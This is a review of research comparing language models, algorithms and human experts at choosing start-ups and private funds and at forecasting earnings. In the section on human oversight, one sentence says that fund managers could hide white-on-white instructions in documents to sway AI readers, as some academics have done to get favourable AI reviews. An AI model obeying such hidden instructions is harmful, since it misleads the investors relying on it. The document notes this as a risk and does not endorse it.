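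| Who picks | Precision where 9% succeed | Precision where 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| Leading venture firms | 23% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Y Combinator | 14% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 2.7% |
| Random choice | 9% | 1.9% |

Given sampling error alone, GPT-4o's corrected figure could be between about 6% and 9%, and GPT-5's between about 13% and 28%. If GPT-5 had recognised ten of its 35 successful founders, removing them would leave its figure at about 14%.

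Researchers still compare precision figures measured at different base rates. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports a precision of 25.1% on the public half of VCBench for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The abstract describes this as roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund, which comes from dividing 25.1% by the average fund's 1.9%. At the real base rate, the random forest's precision would be about 6.2%, or three times the average fund's.

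The correction assumes that the many failures missing from VCBench resemble the ones in it. Chen and colleagues drew on LinkedIn and the funding database Crunchbase, which best cover technology founders with public profiles. Other founders may be easier or harder to judge from their careers.

### Were the models better than the investors?

GPT-4o's picks succeeded 7.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the leading venture firms. But the models could pick any founder in the benchmark, while a venture firm can back only founders who accept its money. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the comparison.

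Every company in the pool had also raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start, so at least one investor had already judged it worth backing. A model that read every application a fund receives would encounter more hopeless cases, and nobody has measured how its error rates would change.

Investors' help probably increases the leading firms' 5.6%, especially since raising $500 million itself counts as success. It may increase the models' figures too, because founders with impressive careers probably attract those same firms. If so, some of the models' correct picks are companies that the firms helped to build.

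A fund can also make only a limited number of investments. About 5,000 American start-ups a year fit the benchmark's description. At the corrected rates, GPT-4o would pick about 200 of them, far more than most funds could back, and 15 of those would succeed. GPT-5 would pick about 22, including four successes. The Chicago firm that Jang and Kaplan studied made about 17 investments a year, so GPT-5 would suit it much better than GPT-4o, despite GPT-5's lower F0.5.

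GPT-4o's small lead could easily disappear if it and the investors had the same access to deals. GPT-5's corrected precision is three times that of the leading firms, which is harder to dismiss, though it rests on 35 successes, some of which may reflect data leakage. The investors could also meet the founders and examine the business, while the models saw only a list of jobs and degrees. If such meetings revealed much about who would succeed, the models should not have come close to matching the investors.

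### Newer models on start-up data

Language models dominated the public VCBench leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM*. Without a language model, the study's random forest reached an F0.5 of 24.6% on the public half of the data, almost the same as GPT-4o's. The forest's cutoff had been tuned to raise that score.

Mahesh and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.2, write screening rules as computer code instead of judging founders one at a time. They gave it 120 example founders, half of them successful, and it proposed thirty rules, such as whether the founder had built an earlier company to more than 200 employees. The researchers kept the rules that beat the base rate by more than chance would explain and combined them in a regression, which had an F0.5 of 27.7%. For a second round, they showed GPT-5.2 the groups of founders that its rules had failed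 to separate. Precision rose from 30.6% to 37.5%, but recall fell from 21.0% to 16.3%.

Mahesh and colleagues report an F0.5 of 25.0% for the second round, but calculating it from the round's precision and recall gives 29.8%. Both rounds' scores are probably too high, because the researchers chose and tested the rules on the same 4,500 founders. Even so, very different methods get similar scores, which fits Ihlamur's view that career records contain only limited information about success.

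Newer models have done worse when given numbers with little context. *PHBench* gave three Gemini models numerical facts about product launches, such as votes and rankings, without the products' names or descriptions. The models had to predict which companies would raise a Series A round. The best model scored 0.034 on average precision, a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.044 for an ordinary regression and about 0.008 for random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the three, scored lowest at 0.023.

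### Richer information and the problem of hindsight

A language model can also read a pitch, a website and press coverage, which should give it more information than a career record alone. But the more it reads, the more likely it is to find evidence of how the company turned out. Three studies from 2026 handled this problem differently.

In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates an investment committee. A language model, GPT-5-mini, breaks broad questions about a company and its team, product and market into smaller ones and answers them from the evidence. It then writes arguments for and against investing, criticises them and rewrites them, keeping only the strongest. The final score is the strength of the case for investing minus the strength of the case against.

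The researchers tested the system on companies that five venture funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. They used old copies of websites and limited web searches to pages from before each company's first funding round. These limits cut 3,441 companies to 259, of which 25% later raised a Series A or larger round. The funds had invested in only six of the 259, and two of those succeeded. Someone picking six at random would get at least two successes nearly half the time, so the sample is far too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the system matched the precision of human investors.

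The system's own result is also weak. On the 130 companies held back for testing, the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible cutoffs, was 0.242, while random ranking would score about 0.25. It did better on the 129 companies used to choose its settings, which is a common sign of fitting to noise. A test set with about 33 successes might not reveal a modest skill, but this result provides no evidence of one.

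In *DealsFlow*, Tang, Carson and their colleagues (2026) used actual financial results to test a screening system that runs at a British fund manager. They used a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna. The model read each company's original pitch and web evidence, then scored it on six categories. A second pass could only lower the scores, to guard against promotional language. The main test covered 142 investments at least three years old, because newer ones had rarely had time to fail.

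The system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the value of each investment relative to its cost, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Between a company the fund had written off and one it had not, the system scored the survivor higher 71% of the time. A regression on sector, stage and the size of the first investment did so 64% of the time. Ranking companies by the size of the first investment alone, a rough sign of the fund's confidence, did so 51% of the time, which is about chance.

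Hindsight could account for some or all of the system's advantage. The web searches had no date limit, the company register showed each firm's current status, and GPT-6 Luna's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. External sources backed up 64% of the relevant categories for the best investments and 38% for the write-offs. Successful companies may have had more evidence at the start, or more may have been published about them online since.

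Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided the problem by having models predict outcomes that had not happened yet. They used thirty American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and to three investors with business degrees, who worked under supervision and without technology.

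The human forecasts' rank correlations with the final results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74, which means it put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. Combining people's forecasts with each other, or with the models' forecasts, did no better than the best model alone.

With thirty projects, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87, and the researchers could know which model was best only after seeing the results. Still, several models beat every human forecaster, and they could not have seen the answers. Kickstarter backers are mostly customers who decide within weeks, whereas a venture investor needs to know whether a company will be enormous in ten years. A model trained on a vast amount of writing by consumers may be much better at predicting what Kickstarter backers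 will do.

### Sorting companies quickly

Many funds want help with the easier job of finding companies of a given kind among thousands. Vismara, Latifi and colleagues, in *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, studied this at Freigeist Capital, a German fund with records of 61,814 young companies. An analyst describes a type of company, and a system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 searches the records for matches. A search took 13.4 seconds on average and cost about seven cents. Vismara and colleagues calculate that the system is 537 times faster than a human analyst, but they assumed the analyst would need two hours and did not time anyone.

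Vismara and colleagues measured the quality of the groupings by how similar the companies within each group were and how different the groups were from one another. On one standard measure, four human analysts scored slightly higher than the system, 0.37 to 0.35. On another, the system scored 70% higher than the analysts. A fund could sort battery and robotics companies into clear groups without knowing which battery company will succeed. Vismara and colleagues chose not to use success as a measure because a fund's own investment makes success more likely.

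They ran one check on later outcomes, using 9,911 companies that the fund had screened in late 2023. By April 2025, companies that the human analysts had selected had about twice the odds of having raised money, compared with similar companies they had passed over. For the system's selections, the odds were about 1.5 times as high. This gap between the analysts and the system could be due to chance. The system did better on survival, judged by whether the company's website still worked. Its selections had 1.9 times the odds of surviving, against 1.2 times for the analysts' selections. Neither outcome shows whether an investor would have made money.

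Tang and Carson timed two analysts at a fund, who each assessed ten new applications by hand and ten with the system's report. The report cut the average time from 44.7 to 18.9 minutes, and half of the shorter time went on checking and correcting it. The cited sources fully supported 84% of the reports' claims, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The applications had no outcomes yet, and the researchers did not compare the quality of the final assessments, so it is unclear whether the faster ones were as good.

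## How pension funds and other investors choose private-market funds

The pension funds and endowments that invest in venture capital also invest in buyout funds, as do insurers and sovereign wealth funds. Buyout funds buy established private companies, usually with borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit. The investors mostly choose fund managers, who then choose the companies. They cannot easily withdraw from a bad choice, because a commitment lasts ten years or more.

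A manager raising a fund sends out a prospectus and usually opens an online archive of contracts, accounts and case studies. Investors meet the manager's staff, check the results of earlier funds, and often pay consultants and lawyers for advice. If an institution commits €20 million, the manager calls for the money in instalments as deals come up and pays money back as companies are sold.

### Thousands of pages, very few results

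*Limited Partners vs Unlimited Technologies* (Phalippou, 2025) explains why the choice of a private-market fund is hard to model. A listed company publishes standard accounts every quarter, and its share price reacts quickly. A private fund reports quarterly at best, and its figures are three to six months old when they arrive. Managers choose the format, often change it from one fund to the next, and select what to disclose with the next fundraising in mind. Outcomes take four to ten years to appear, and a typical buyout fund takes about twelve years to sell all its investments. A researcher who trains a model on one generation of funds, tests it on another and validates it on a third therefore needs nearly thirty years of history, over which the funds, the contracts and the economy have all changed.

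Investors nevertheless have far more documents than they can read. On the podcast The Agentic Allocator, Phalippou, a financial economist at Oxford, recalled one fund that came with 2,000 to 3,000 pages. He said the Californian pension fund CalPERS has about 200 active private equity funds, which own 2,000 to 3,000 companies and send a report on each every quarter. But the data are scarce, because 3,000 pages about one fund add only one outcome to learn from.

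Researchers can shorten the wait by scoring funds early, but early scores are noisier. According to Phalippou, about two thirds of the funds that are ahead of their peers after five years are still ahead after ten. If a third of funds move from ahead to behind, or the reverse, between the two dates, a rule that picks eventual winners 60% of the time will appear to be right only about 53% of the time at year five. Detecting that smaller advantage over chance takes about nine times as many funds.

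### The human record

The obvious way to judge a manager is by their last fund, and early studies found that managers who did well with one fund tended to do well with the next. *Informing Private Equity Selection for Limited Partners using Machine Learning* (Cavagnaro, Kong and Wang, 2025) reviews later work in which this pattern largely disappears for buyout funds raised after 2000 but continues for venture funds.

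A manager's last fund is a poor guide to the next one because investors have to judge it early. Managers usually start raising a new fund when the previous one is about three years old and has sold few of its companies, so its results depend mostly on the manager's own valuations. Cavagnaro and colleagues cite studies showing that managers time their fundraising to peaks in those valuations, which predict final returns poorly.

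Whether managers also exaggerate is disputed. In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, Kaplan (2018) describes a test that he and two co-authors ran on 2,071 buyout and venture funds, using data from more than 200 institutional investors. The 2019 journal article of the same title found that some underperforming managers inflated their returns while raising money, but were less likely to raise another fund. According to the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, investors did not take interim figures at face value and gave more weight to cash that funds had paid out. The best managers understated their valuations to protect their reputations.

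Other researchers disagree about whether managers inflate valuations to create these peaks. GlobeSt's *New Research Suggests Private Equity Firms More Likely to Manipulate Performance* (2021) reports that Jelic, Zhou and Ahmad found that firms under fundraising pressure were more likely to manipulate their figures, whatever their reputation. According to Institutional Investor's *Private Equity Managers Are More Honest Than You Think*, the economist Niklas Hüther confirmed that buyout valuations peak during fundraising, but concluded from individual deals that exaggeration was not the reason. Managers may instead raise money when their companies are doing well.

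Investors may see through inflated figures without being able to pick good funds. Fernández Tamayo, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Partners versus Unlimited Machines*, studied 395 buyout and similar funds raised between 1999 and 2016. Funds raised money faster when they were larger or when their managers had more experience or better past results, but neither these features nor the speed of fundraising predicted the funds' returns.

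Investors could choose well and still get that result. If they spot a good manager and invest heavily, the fund may grow too large to find enough good deals, and its return will fall towards the average. Fernández Tamayo and colleagues also cite a 2019 study that found some institutions persistently choosing better funds than others. That skill may come partly from soft information, such as how a manager handled trouble during an earlier investment. The research does not separate the institutions' own judgment from their consultants' advice.

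### Predicting returns from a prospectus

Fernández Tamayo and colleagues then tested whether an algorithm could find useful information in the prospectuses, which came from the archive of a large European investor. Two of the five researchers worked for the investment firm Unigestion, which helped with data. The prospectuses averaged 84 pages, but the researchers used only the section in which managers explain their strategy, about 2,800 words long.

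They broke each strategy section into phrases of two or three words, such as "due diligence process". A phrase scored highly if a prospectus used it often and few others used it. This produced 37,001 different phrases for 395 funds. They then trained the same type of algorithm as in the angel study to predict success from these scores. A fund counted as successful if its multiple (the value of the fund plus the cash paid out, divided by the money paid in) beat the median for funds of the same type and year.

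In the strictest test, the researchers trained the algorithm on 122 funds raised between 2003 and 2007, using only results known by the end of 2013. They tested it on 72 funds raised from 2014 to 2016. Given a fund that outperformed and one that did not, the algorithm ranked the better one higher 63% of the time. The top-rated third of funds had an average multiple of 1.99, against 1.65 for the bottom-rated third. The researchers estimated this gap at about 6% a year.

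The algorithm was very overconfident. It gave the funds in its top third an average chance of outperforming of almost 100%, and those in its bottom third almost 0%. In the top third, 16 of the 24 funds (67%) outperformed, compared with 42% in the bottom third. A random draw of 24 from these 72 funds would do at least as well as the top third about 6% of the time. The gap in multiples is harder to attribute to luck. But all 72 funds were investing in the same few years, so one boom could have lifted many of them together, and their multiples in 2022 still included managers' valuations of unsold companies. A simpler algorithm also did worse on the smaller training sample.

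In an earlier draft of *Limited Partners versus Unlimited Machines*, the researchers say their sample is too small for a realistic test using only information available at the time. The later draft's strict test comes closer to this, but 122 funds is still very few for learning about 37,001 phrases.

Cavagnaro and colleagues used more funds and simpler information. They gave six algorithms facts about 1,402 buyout and venture funds raised between 1990 and 2011, such as fund size, the manager's experience and the amount of money flowing into the industry. The algorithms had to identify the quarter of funds with the highest yearly returns. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers trained them on a random 85% of the funds and tested them on the rest. For three of the six, the chosen funds returned more than 30% a year on average, compared with 14% for the whole sample.

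Most of the algorithms also beat both choosing funds at random and investing with managers whose last fund was in the top quarter. The gains were large for buyout funds and weak for venture funds. Splitting the data randomly lets an algorithm learn from funds raised after the ones it is tested on, so the researchers repeated the test in time order from 2007 and got similar results.

This conflicts with the prospectus study, in which algorithms trained on fund size and past performance had no predictive power. The larger sample may explain the difference. The measure of success may also explain it, because a manager can raise a fund's yearly return by borrowing for a few months before calling for investors' money. Fernández Tamayo and colleagues point out that a manager who always does this will have high yearly returns in every fund. An algorithm could therefore learn to recognise a manager's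 borrowing habits instead of skill.

### What managers write about their companies

Once a fund is running, its managers write a few sentences about each company every half-year or so. In *Would I lie to you?*, Fernández Tamayo, Braun and colleagues (2025) collected 25,103 of these reports on 1,932 investments. They used FinBERT, a language model trained on financial documents, to label each sentence negative, neutral or positive, and averaged the labels into a tone score from −1 to 1.

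Companies described in positive terms later gained an average of 0.83 times the money invested, beyond the value already reported, compared with 0.31 times for those described in negative terms. After the researchers controlled for the company's finances and current valuation, a report one standard deviation more positive than average was associated with an extra gain of 0.24 times the money invested. A valuation one standard deviation above average was associated with an extra gain of 0.07 times.

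The tone mattered most while managers were raising their next fund, when investors were deciding whether to back them again. During that period, the link between tone and later performance was about a third stronger, and valuations no longer predicted later performance. On the podcast, Phalippou gave the example of two managers who each value a company at 1.2 times its cost after a year, one with an enthusiastic report and the other with a flat one. The flat report is a bad sign, and its author may have raised the valuation only to help with fundraising.

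The researchers also trained algorithms on tone, valuations and company accounts, using only companies sold before a given date. They tested them on companies bought after that date, using information available one year after purchase. Companies that one algorithm predicted would beat the median returned 3.34 times the investment, and the others returned 1.70 times. Both figures are probably higher than an investor would have earned, because the test included only companies sold by June 2024. In the full sample, unsold companies stood at about 0.6 times their cost.

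Tone works with little data partly because FinBERT had already learned to recognise it from other text. The prospectus algorithm had to estimate the value of thousands of phrases from a few hundred funds. FinBERT reduces a page of comments to one number, so the researchers only had to estimate how much that number matters. The number measures human judgment, because managers know how their companies are doing and their choice of words reveals things that their valuations leave out. The researchers suggest that a careful investor could learn to read the same signals, but they did not test any investors.

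### Forecasting the timing of cash

Institutions also have to forecast when managers will call for money and when they will return it. An institution that guesses wrong may have to sell other assets in a falling market to meet a call. Many use models with fixed curves based on past averages, such as a pacing model from Yale. These curves cannot adjust when interest rates jump or sales of companies fall sharply.

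Phalippou reports that Karatas, Klinkert and Hirsa (2021) trained neural networks on funds' cash flows together with interest rates, market volatility and credit conditions. The networks forecast new cases more accurately than the fixed curves, especially the timing of payments, though only over a limited horizon. Forecasting cash flows gives a model more to learn from than forecasting final returns, because a twelve-year fund produces 48 quarterly cash flows but only one final return. However, the quarters are not independent, and a better cash forecast does not show an institution which manager to choose. The researchers compared the networks with a formula, so the result does not show whether they would beat an experienced treasurer.

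### Has anyone tested investors against a model?

No published study appears to have given institutional investors and a model the same funds and compared their choices. The closest comparison is in the prospectus study, which uses the speed of fundraising to measure investor demand. The table shows the average multiple of all 72 test funds and of the 18 funds, or top quarter, ranked highest by each method. The algorithm in this comparison was trained on results up to 2022, which nobody had when the funds were raising money.

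| Method of choosing | Average multiple |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's highest-rated quarter | 2.09 |
| Quarter that raised money fastest | 1.95 |
| All 72 funds | 1.86 |
| Quarter whose managers had the best previous fund | 1.72 |

With so few funds, the 0.14 gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran a fairer version of the test, using only results known by the end of 2013. The algorithm's top five funds in each year had a multiple of 2.3, compared with 2.1 for the five that raised money fastest. This difference is also small, and each group had 15 funds.

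SKEMA Business School, where two of the researchers work, says the study shows AI can pick top funds better than many institutional investors. The study did not compare the algorithm with any institution's picks. Fast fundraising reflects the combined demand of many investors, some much better at choosing funds than others. An institution that meets managers may also know things that aren't in a prospectus.

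Without a contest between people and a model, it remains unknown which chooses funds better, and the lack of a proven model does not mean that people choose well. A contest would take a long time. If a model's funds beat the median 60% of the time and an institution's 50%, detecting that difference reliably would take almost 400 picks on each side. An institution that backs ten funds a year would need about 40 years to make that many.

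A test using old archives would be quicker. The European investor that supplied the prospectuses invested in 100 of the 395 funds, and the returns of the other 295 are known because other investors backed them. Researchers could therefore compare its choices with a model's without the missing outcomes that complicate studies of venture capital. With about 100 picks each, they could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. The sample would still omit managers who failed to raise their funds.

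### The case for human oversight

Phalippou thinks AI should help institutions without replacing their judgment. He argues that language models cannot predict returns on their own because they have not learned which funds succeeded. This seems too strong, since language models that were not fitted to past cases could distinguish successful founders from unsuccessful ones to some extent. His warning about hindsight is more convincing, because a model asked to judge a 2010 prospectus may have been trained on text that reveals how the fund turned out.

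His strongest argument is that once managers know software reads their documents, they have an incentive to write for it. Important details about fees already sit in footnotes, and managers could bury them deeper. They could also hide instructions in white text on a white page, as some academics have done to get favourable reviews from AI systems. An algorithm that rewards certain phrases in a prospectus is even easier to manipulate, since any manager can copy the phrases. The tone of reports could stop being a useful signal for the same reason.

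Phalippou also wants economic reasoning built into the models. He and two co-authors found in 2012 that buyout returns depend on how easily companies can refinance their debts. He argues that a model that only finds patterns would probably miss this, while someone who understands borrowing would expect it. This is a modest predictive theory, useful when interest rates move outside the range in the data.

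The argument against leaving the reading to people is that no team can read thousands of company reports every quarter, so most would go unread. Text models turn those reports into information that investors can compare across funds. Some managers now forbid investors to put fund documents into language models, which would prevent this use if the bans hold.

Oversight is most useful where a person can check the answer quickly. Managers often adjust a company's reported earnings by leaving out costs they call exceptional. Phalippou therefore advises investors to ask a model for every passage that defines or qualifies the earnings figure, not just the figure itself. An analyst can compare those passages with the document the same day. But an analyst who overrules a model's ranking of managers may wait ten years to learn whether that was wise. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm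 did worse than it would have, and nobody has measured whether fund investors do better.

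## Analysts and machines forecasting company earnings

Private funds report late and in formats their managers choose, but companies listed on a stock exchange publish accounts on a fixed timetable. Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast each company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares, and they usually find out within a year how accurate they were. The widest international comparison found that analysts beat algorithms in forecasts for the coming year, even though algorithms should win easily here if they do better where data are plentiful and people do better where data are scarce.

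### One algorithm for each stock market

*Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) compares analysts with algorithms in 47 stock markets between 1985 and 2024. Whenever an analyst published a forecast, an algorithm made one for the same company on the same day. Ye trained a separate algorithm for each country and retrained it every year on the previous five years of local data. The algorithms used 28 economic indicators, such as inflation and interest rates, and more than 200 facts about each company's accounts and shares. They did not use news, company announcements or analysts' forecasts.

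The forecast closer to the actual earnings won. Ye had enough data for 45 of the markets, with about 1.9 million pairs of forecasts. The table shows a selection, with errors as a percentage of the share price.

| Market | Pairs of forecasts | Analyst closer | Algorithm's median error | Analysts' median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,058,816 | 87.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Canada | 387,908 | 79.2% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
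| Germany | 42,289 | 78.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| China | 37,996 | 76.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Thailand | 9,999 | 74.2% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Turkey | 4,276 | 73.3% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| India | 4,268 | 82.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Kuwait | 78 | 53.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Analysts beat the algorithms more than half the time in all 45 markets, but the algorithms were weak. For an American share that costs $100 and earns $5 a year, the algorithm's median error is $3.60, nearly three quarters of the earnings. Repeating last year's figure would probably come closer for many established companies.

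The algorithms also seem to have had older information. Ye describes the two sides as having the same information, but the listed American inputs appear to be year-end accounts and share returns up to the year end. An analyst forecasting in November may have seen three quarterly reports for the year being forecast. By January the year is over, and the company has only to announce its results. The analysts' large lead therefore reflects their fresher information as well as their judgment.

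### Soft information, bias and noise

Ye's earlier draft, *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (2025), divided the difference between an analyst's forecast and the algorithm's into three parts: soft information, which the analyst has and the algorithm does not; bias, a predictable tendency to guess too high or too low; and noise, random variation between analysts. The method comes from *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021), which applied it to American companies.

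Ye first removes everything the algorithm could predict from public data, both from the analysts' forecasts and from the actual earnings. Let Θ be the variance of the soft information in what remains, α the share of that information that analysts put into their forecasts, and Σ the variance of the noise. Three measurements then identify these quantities:

- the covariance between an analyst's remaining forecast and the remaining earnings is αΘ
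- the covariance between two analysts' remaining forecasts for the same company is α²Θ
- the variance of the remaining forecasts is α²Θ + Σ

Noise does not affect the covariances because one analyst's random errors are unrelated to another's and to the company's results. Suppose the three measurements, in squared cents per share, are 80, 64 and 84. Then α is 64/80, or 0.8, Θ is 80/0.8, or 100, and Σ is 84 − 64, or 20. The square root of Θ is 10, so the analysts' soft information typically moves earnings by about ten cents a share, and they use 80% of it.

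To measure bias, Ye trains a second algorithm to predict what the analysts will forecast. Any gap between that prediction and the first algorithm's prediction of earnings is a mistake that one could have seen coming. If Δ is the average squared gap, the analysts' advantage in expected squared error is

Θ × (1 − (1 − α)²) − Σ − Δ

In the example, this is 96 − 20 − Δ, so analysts forecast more accurately unless their bias is large. If Θ falls to 20 and Σ rises to 40 for forecasts two years ahead, the result is about −21 even without bias, and the algorithm forecasts more accurately.

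De Silva and Thesmar found that analysts do better than statistical forecasts in the short run and worse in the long run, as noise and bias in the analysts' forecasts grow. They described the analysts' information advantage as constant over time in their 2021 draft, but as decaying rapidly in the published version. Ye found that analysts in many countries did better on forecasts less than a year out, and that algorithms caught up beyond two years. Ye charts the information advantage, noise and bias but doesn't publish estimates of their size.

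"Soft information" is used loosely here. It includes private conversations with managers, but also news articles and company statements that anyone can read. The category would be smaller if the algorithm were better or could read text.

### The start of a crisis

Analysts had their largest lead over algorithms at the start of economic shocks, according to Ye's earlier draft. Early in the 2020 pandemic, analysts expected the disruption to pass quickly, and their forecasts beat the algorithms'. As the crisis continued, analysts became too pessimistic and the algorithms overtook them. Ye describes a similar early lead in the dot-com collapse and the 2008 financial crisis.

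An algorithm trained on calm years treats the first bad figures as an ordinary dip. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) shows that corporate earnings fell by roughly a third during the 2008 crisis, far more than calm years would suggest. An analyst who hears that the government has closed every restaurant can cut the forecast for a restaurant chain the same day. The closure is a broken-leg cue for a whole industry. Once the new conditions appear in the data, the algorithm adjusts, while analysts revise their forecasts erratically.

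The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it first appears. Ye counts more than 200 shocks, but they come from only ten different events. Four of these (the early-1990s recession, the dot-com collapse, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic) are counted once for each of the 47 countries, which accounts for 188 of the 210 entries. The draft also does not report the size of the analysts' early lead, so it is hard to say how much the lead matters or how often it would recur.

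### Does poor information favour analysts?

According to the same draft, dated July 2025, analysts' advantage is particularly evident in emerging markets, where companies disclose little and algorithms have less to learn from. That would support the idea that people do better when data are scarce. According to the November 2025 version, however, analysts' lead over algorithms is larger in countries with better information. Ye repeated the later conclusion in a conference poster.

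The published win rates support the November version. Analysts' average win rate across countries was 79.8% in the 23 developed markets and 75.5% in the 22 emerging ones. Ye also compared countries by the quality of their public data services, scored from 0 to 100. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the analysts' win rate. Analysts also tended to win more often in countries with higher scores for government transparency and access to information.

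The difference is modest, and Ye's tests probably overstate how certain it is. They allow for forecasts for the same company being related, but every company in a country has the same information score, so the comparison is really between a few dozen countries rather than hundreds of thousands of forecasts. Judging by the lists of inputs, the algorithms outside North America also seem to have used a more recent share price than the American one did, which could have widened the analysts' lead in the United States.

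Both drafts could be partly right. Soft information might make up more of what analysts contribute in emerging markets, while greater noise and bias there reduce their overall lead. Ye's July draft says that noise and bias grow faster in those countries during a crisis. The November draft still says in one passage that Thailand's weak data favour human judgment and that its gap in accuracy is wider than America's, but Ye's table shows a median gap of 1.1% of the share price in Thailand and 2.7% in the United States.

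Scarce information seems to hurt analysts at least as much as it hurts algorithms. The algorithm's median error was only about a tenth larger in Turkey than in the United States, while the analysts' error was more than three times as large. Turkish earnings may be harder to predict, though that should have hurt the algorithm too. None of these markets is as short of data as start-up investing, however, since even in Turkey analysts see company accounts and learn the results every year.

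Ye tested the explanation using MiFID II, a European reform that from 2018 made fund managers pay separately for research. Brokerages cut back on analysts, who then had less reason to gather soft information. Algorithms' win rate rose by about three percentage points more in Europe than elsewhere, or four in a second version of the test. This fits the idea that analysts' lead depends on how much effort they put into gathering information.

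A second test, of countries adopting common international accounting standards, is much less convincing. By one method, algorithms' win rate appears to have fallen by 19 points after the change, which is nearly their entire usual win rate. A simpler method gives a fall of about three points, which could be due to chance. Ye's paper describes the result as helping analysts in one passage and algorithms in another.

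### Is the gap closing?

Ye concludes that algorithms have improved faster than analysts. Between 2016 and 2022, the analysts' win rate fell by about half a percentage point a year, after allowing for differences in countries' data services. In data from 2013 to 2021, it fell by a tenth of a point a year, too little to distinguish from no change. The decline is recent, since the analysts' win rate rose by about 0.2 points a year from the 1980s to 2010.

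The change is also uneven across countries: the American win rate stayed between about 85% and 90%, while analysts in Indonesia and Thailand lost more ground. Ye attributes the change to better technology and better data. But the study used the same kinds of algorithm every year, so better algorithms cannot explain much of it. More and cleaner data are a likelier cause, along with any changes in the analysts' own work.

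The University of York's *AI outperforms humans in predicting company profits, study finds* (2026) describes machine learning that beat people at predicting whether a company's profits would rise or fall. That is easier than predicting the exact amount, as Ye's algorithms had to, so the two results do not conflict.

### Putting analysts and algorithms together

Analysts and algorithms make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts can help. Ye cites a 2018 study by Ball and Ghysels in which automated earnings forecasts contained information that analysts' forecasts lacked. Ye's early experiments, which added analysts' forecasts to the algorithm's inputs, also suggested that the two complement each other.

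Sean Cao and three co-authors tested the combination on share prices in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024). Their algorithm used company disclosures as well as numerical data to predict prices twelve months ahead. It beat human analysts on 55.9% of predictions, according to Inquire Europe, a research institute for investors. The researchers chose prices because managers have some discretion over the earnings they report. That discretion also matters for Ye's results, because a company that adjusts its earnings to meet analysts' forecasts makes the analysts look more accurate.

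Cao and colleagues found that analysts did better than the algorithm where institutional knowledge was important, such as for companies in financial distress or with valuable intangible assets. The algorithm did better where information was transparent but there was a lot of it. Ye found something similar when comparing companies. The analysts' lead was smaller for firms with a lot of easily valued assets, such as stock and unpaid invoices, and larger for firms holding a lot of cash, whose value depends on what managers plan to do with it. Ye's finding that good information favours analysts came from comparing countries, so it does not necessarily contradict these results.

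Adding analysts' forecasts to the algorithm substantially reduced extreme errors. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), a summary by the researchers, says that analysts with AI help can still beat an algorithm without human input. In the Kickstarter forecasts, by contrast, combining people's predictions with a language model's did no better than the best model alone. Perhaps the analysts had information the algorithm lacked, whereas the Kickstarter forecasters saw the same descriptions as the models.

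Giving analysts AI tools does not always improve their forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) found that after the data company FactSet added an AI platform in 2023, analysts' reports drew on 40% more sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The researchers think the analysts struggled to make sense of so much material, especially when they were busy. *AI-powered Analysts*, by contrast, found that brokerages that invested more in AI made more accurate earnings forecasts. The gains were larger for analysts who knew a company less well, and AI seemed to help by reducing tiredness and excessive optimism. Brokerages that invest in AI may also hire better analysts, which could explain part of the difference.

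A language model could read the news and company statements that Ye's algorithms did not use. Testing this on past earnings raises the same hindsight problem as with start-ups. Ye therefore proposed using language models only to measure the tone of documents, such as transcripts of managers' calls with investors, and adding those measurements to the algorithm's inputs. The November paper leaves that comparison to future research.

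### Predicting what fund managers will do

Fund managers' trades make it easier to see whether analysts' judgment adds anything beyond routine. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a neural network to predict the trades of 1,706 actively managed American mutual funds, in which people choose the shares, between 1990 and 2023. For each holding, the network predicted whether the fund would buy more, sell some or do nothing in the next quarter, counting changes under 1% as nothing. They trained it on five years of a fund's behaviour and tested it on the next two.

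The network was right 71% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common choice, so it made about 40% fewer errors. Managers were easier to predict if they had been in the job longer or ran several funds, and harder if they had more of their own money in the fund.

Shares whose trades the network mispredicted returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for those it predicted correctly. The least predictable fifth of managers beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following year, while the most predictable fifth fell short by 0.42%. When Goldberg built formulas that imitated psychologists, the judgments the formulas failed to reproduce were almost worthless. Fund managers' unpredictable decisions seem to have some value, perhaps because managers can look for new information, while the psychologists had only a fixed set of test scores.

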